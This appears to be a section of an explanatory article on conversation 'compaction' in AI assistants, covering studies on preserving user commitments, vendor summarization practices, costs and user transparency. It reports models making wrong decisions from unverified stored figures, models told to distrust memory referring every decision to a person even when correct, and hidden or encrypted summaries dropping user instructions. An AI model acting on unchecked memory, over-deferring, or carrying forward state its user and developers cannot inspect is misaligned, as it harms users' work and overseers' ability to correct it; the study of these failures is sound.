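Preserving a label helps only if the model acts on it. When Chen and colleagues told models which proposals the user had accepted, the share of pairs that Qwen3.8-Flash got right rose from 9% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from 7% to 41%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero. They also built a ledger, much like the table above, that lists who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which messages show this. Software checks the ledger before the assistant takes any important action. With this system and the full history, DeepSeek's score rose from 6% to 56% and Qwen's from 13% to 49%.

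Some of that gain comes from the checks. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues removed the ledger but kept the same rules and access to the original dialogue. DeepSeek did clearly better with the ledger, while Qwen showed no significant difference.

A simple warning is less reliable. In a budget-approval test in *Manufactured Confidence*, marking a stored figure as unverified cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong decisions from 67% to 6%, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 66%. Telling models outright to distrust their memory made them refer every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. Three models decided correctly every time once they could check a second source. The equivalent for the shop model would be access to the order records, which would show whether visitors were reaching the checkout and failing to pay.

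None of these tests involved a wrong diagnosis that good evidence later contradicted. A direct test would give one group of models the plain summary and another the labelled one, then add either the checkout news or a trivial complaint.

### How current products compact conversations

AI companies usually call context summarization "compaction". According to *Slipstream* (2026), it is now routine for agents, and software often triggers it well before the context is full because models tend to perform worse as the context grows.

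Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* explains that if a paying user has turned on code execution, Claude summarizes earlier messages when a chat approaches the context limit. The limit is 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5 and 200,000 for Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 5 summarizes at 500,000. The full chat remains stored, so Claude can still look up the earlier messages. For developers, Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction, which also summarizes earlier messages, as the main method for long conversations. It also describes ways to clear only tool results or the model's old reasoning.

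OpenAI offers developers a similar service. In one example from OpenAI's *Compaction*, the service starts when the context reaches 200,000 tokens. It returns an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". In another example, OpenAI shows the user's own message in plain text beside the encrypted item. These guides don't describe what the ChatGPT app does.

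Shorter contexts don't always save money. Each reset in ERGO requires two extra runs of the model, and Anthropic warns that chats long enough to need compaction use up more of a user's allowance. In Min and Chen's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 18.6 steps per task with summaries and 12.1 with the full history. For ordinary chats, Huang and colleagues trained a small program to decide at each turn whether the model needed its old replies. This kept more than 99% of the performance at 87% of the cost.

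The loss of commitments may be worse in practice than in tests. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that no method consistently beat the model's own default summary, even one that also saved the full context to a file. But it points out that in real sessions much of the context is user instructions that exist nowhere else. If the shop owner said at turn 4 never to discount the gift boxes and the summary leaves this out, the model can't recover the instruction from the shop's files.

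Users may also not realize that the context has changed. The owner can still scroll through the whole chat and may assume the model is reading it too. Claude sometimes shows that it is "organizing its thoughts", but this doesn't tell the user that a summary has replaced some of the messages. Anthropic presents it as a benefit that the conversation continues "seamlessly", and for most chats it probably is, since few people want to approve a summary in the middle of a task.

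Telling users about a summary matters most when it contains a diagnosis or a decision. If the model misstates the owner's view in a reply, the owner can correct it in the next message. If the same mistake is in a hidden summary, the owner can't see it, and if the summary is encrypted, neither can the developer. The software could show the assumptions it is about to carry forward and let the owner change "sales fell because of price" back to "the prices are probably too high" before the model continued.
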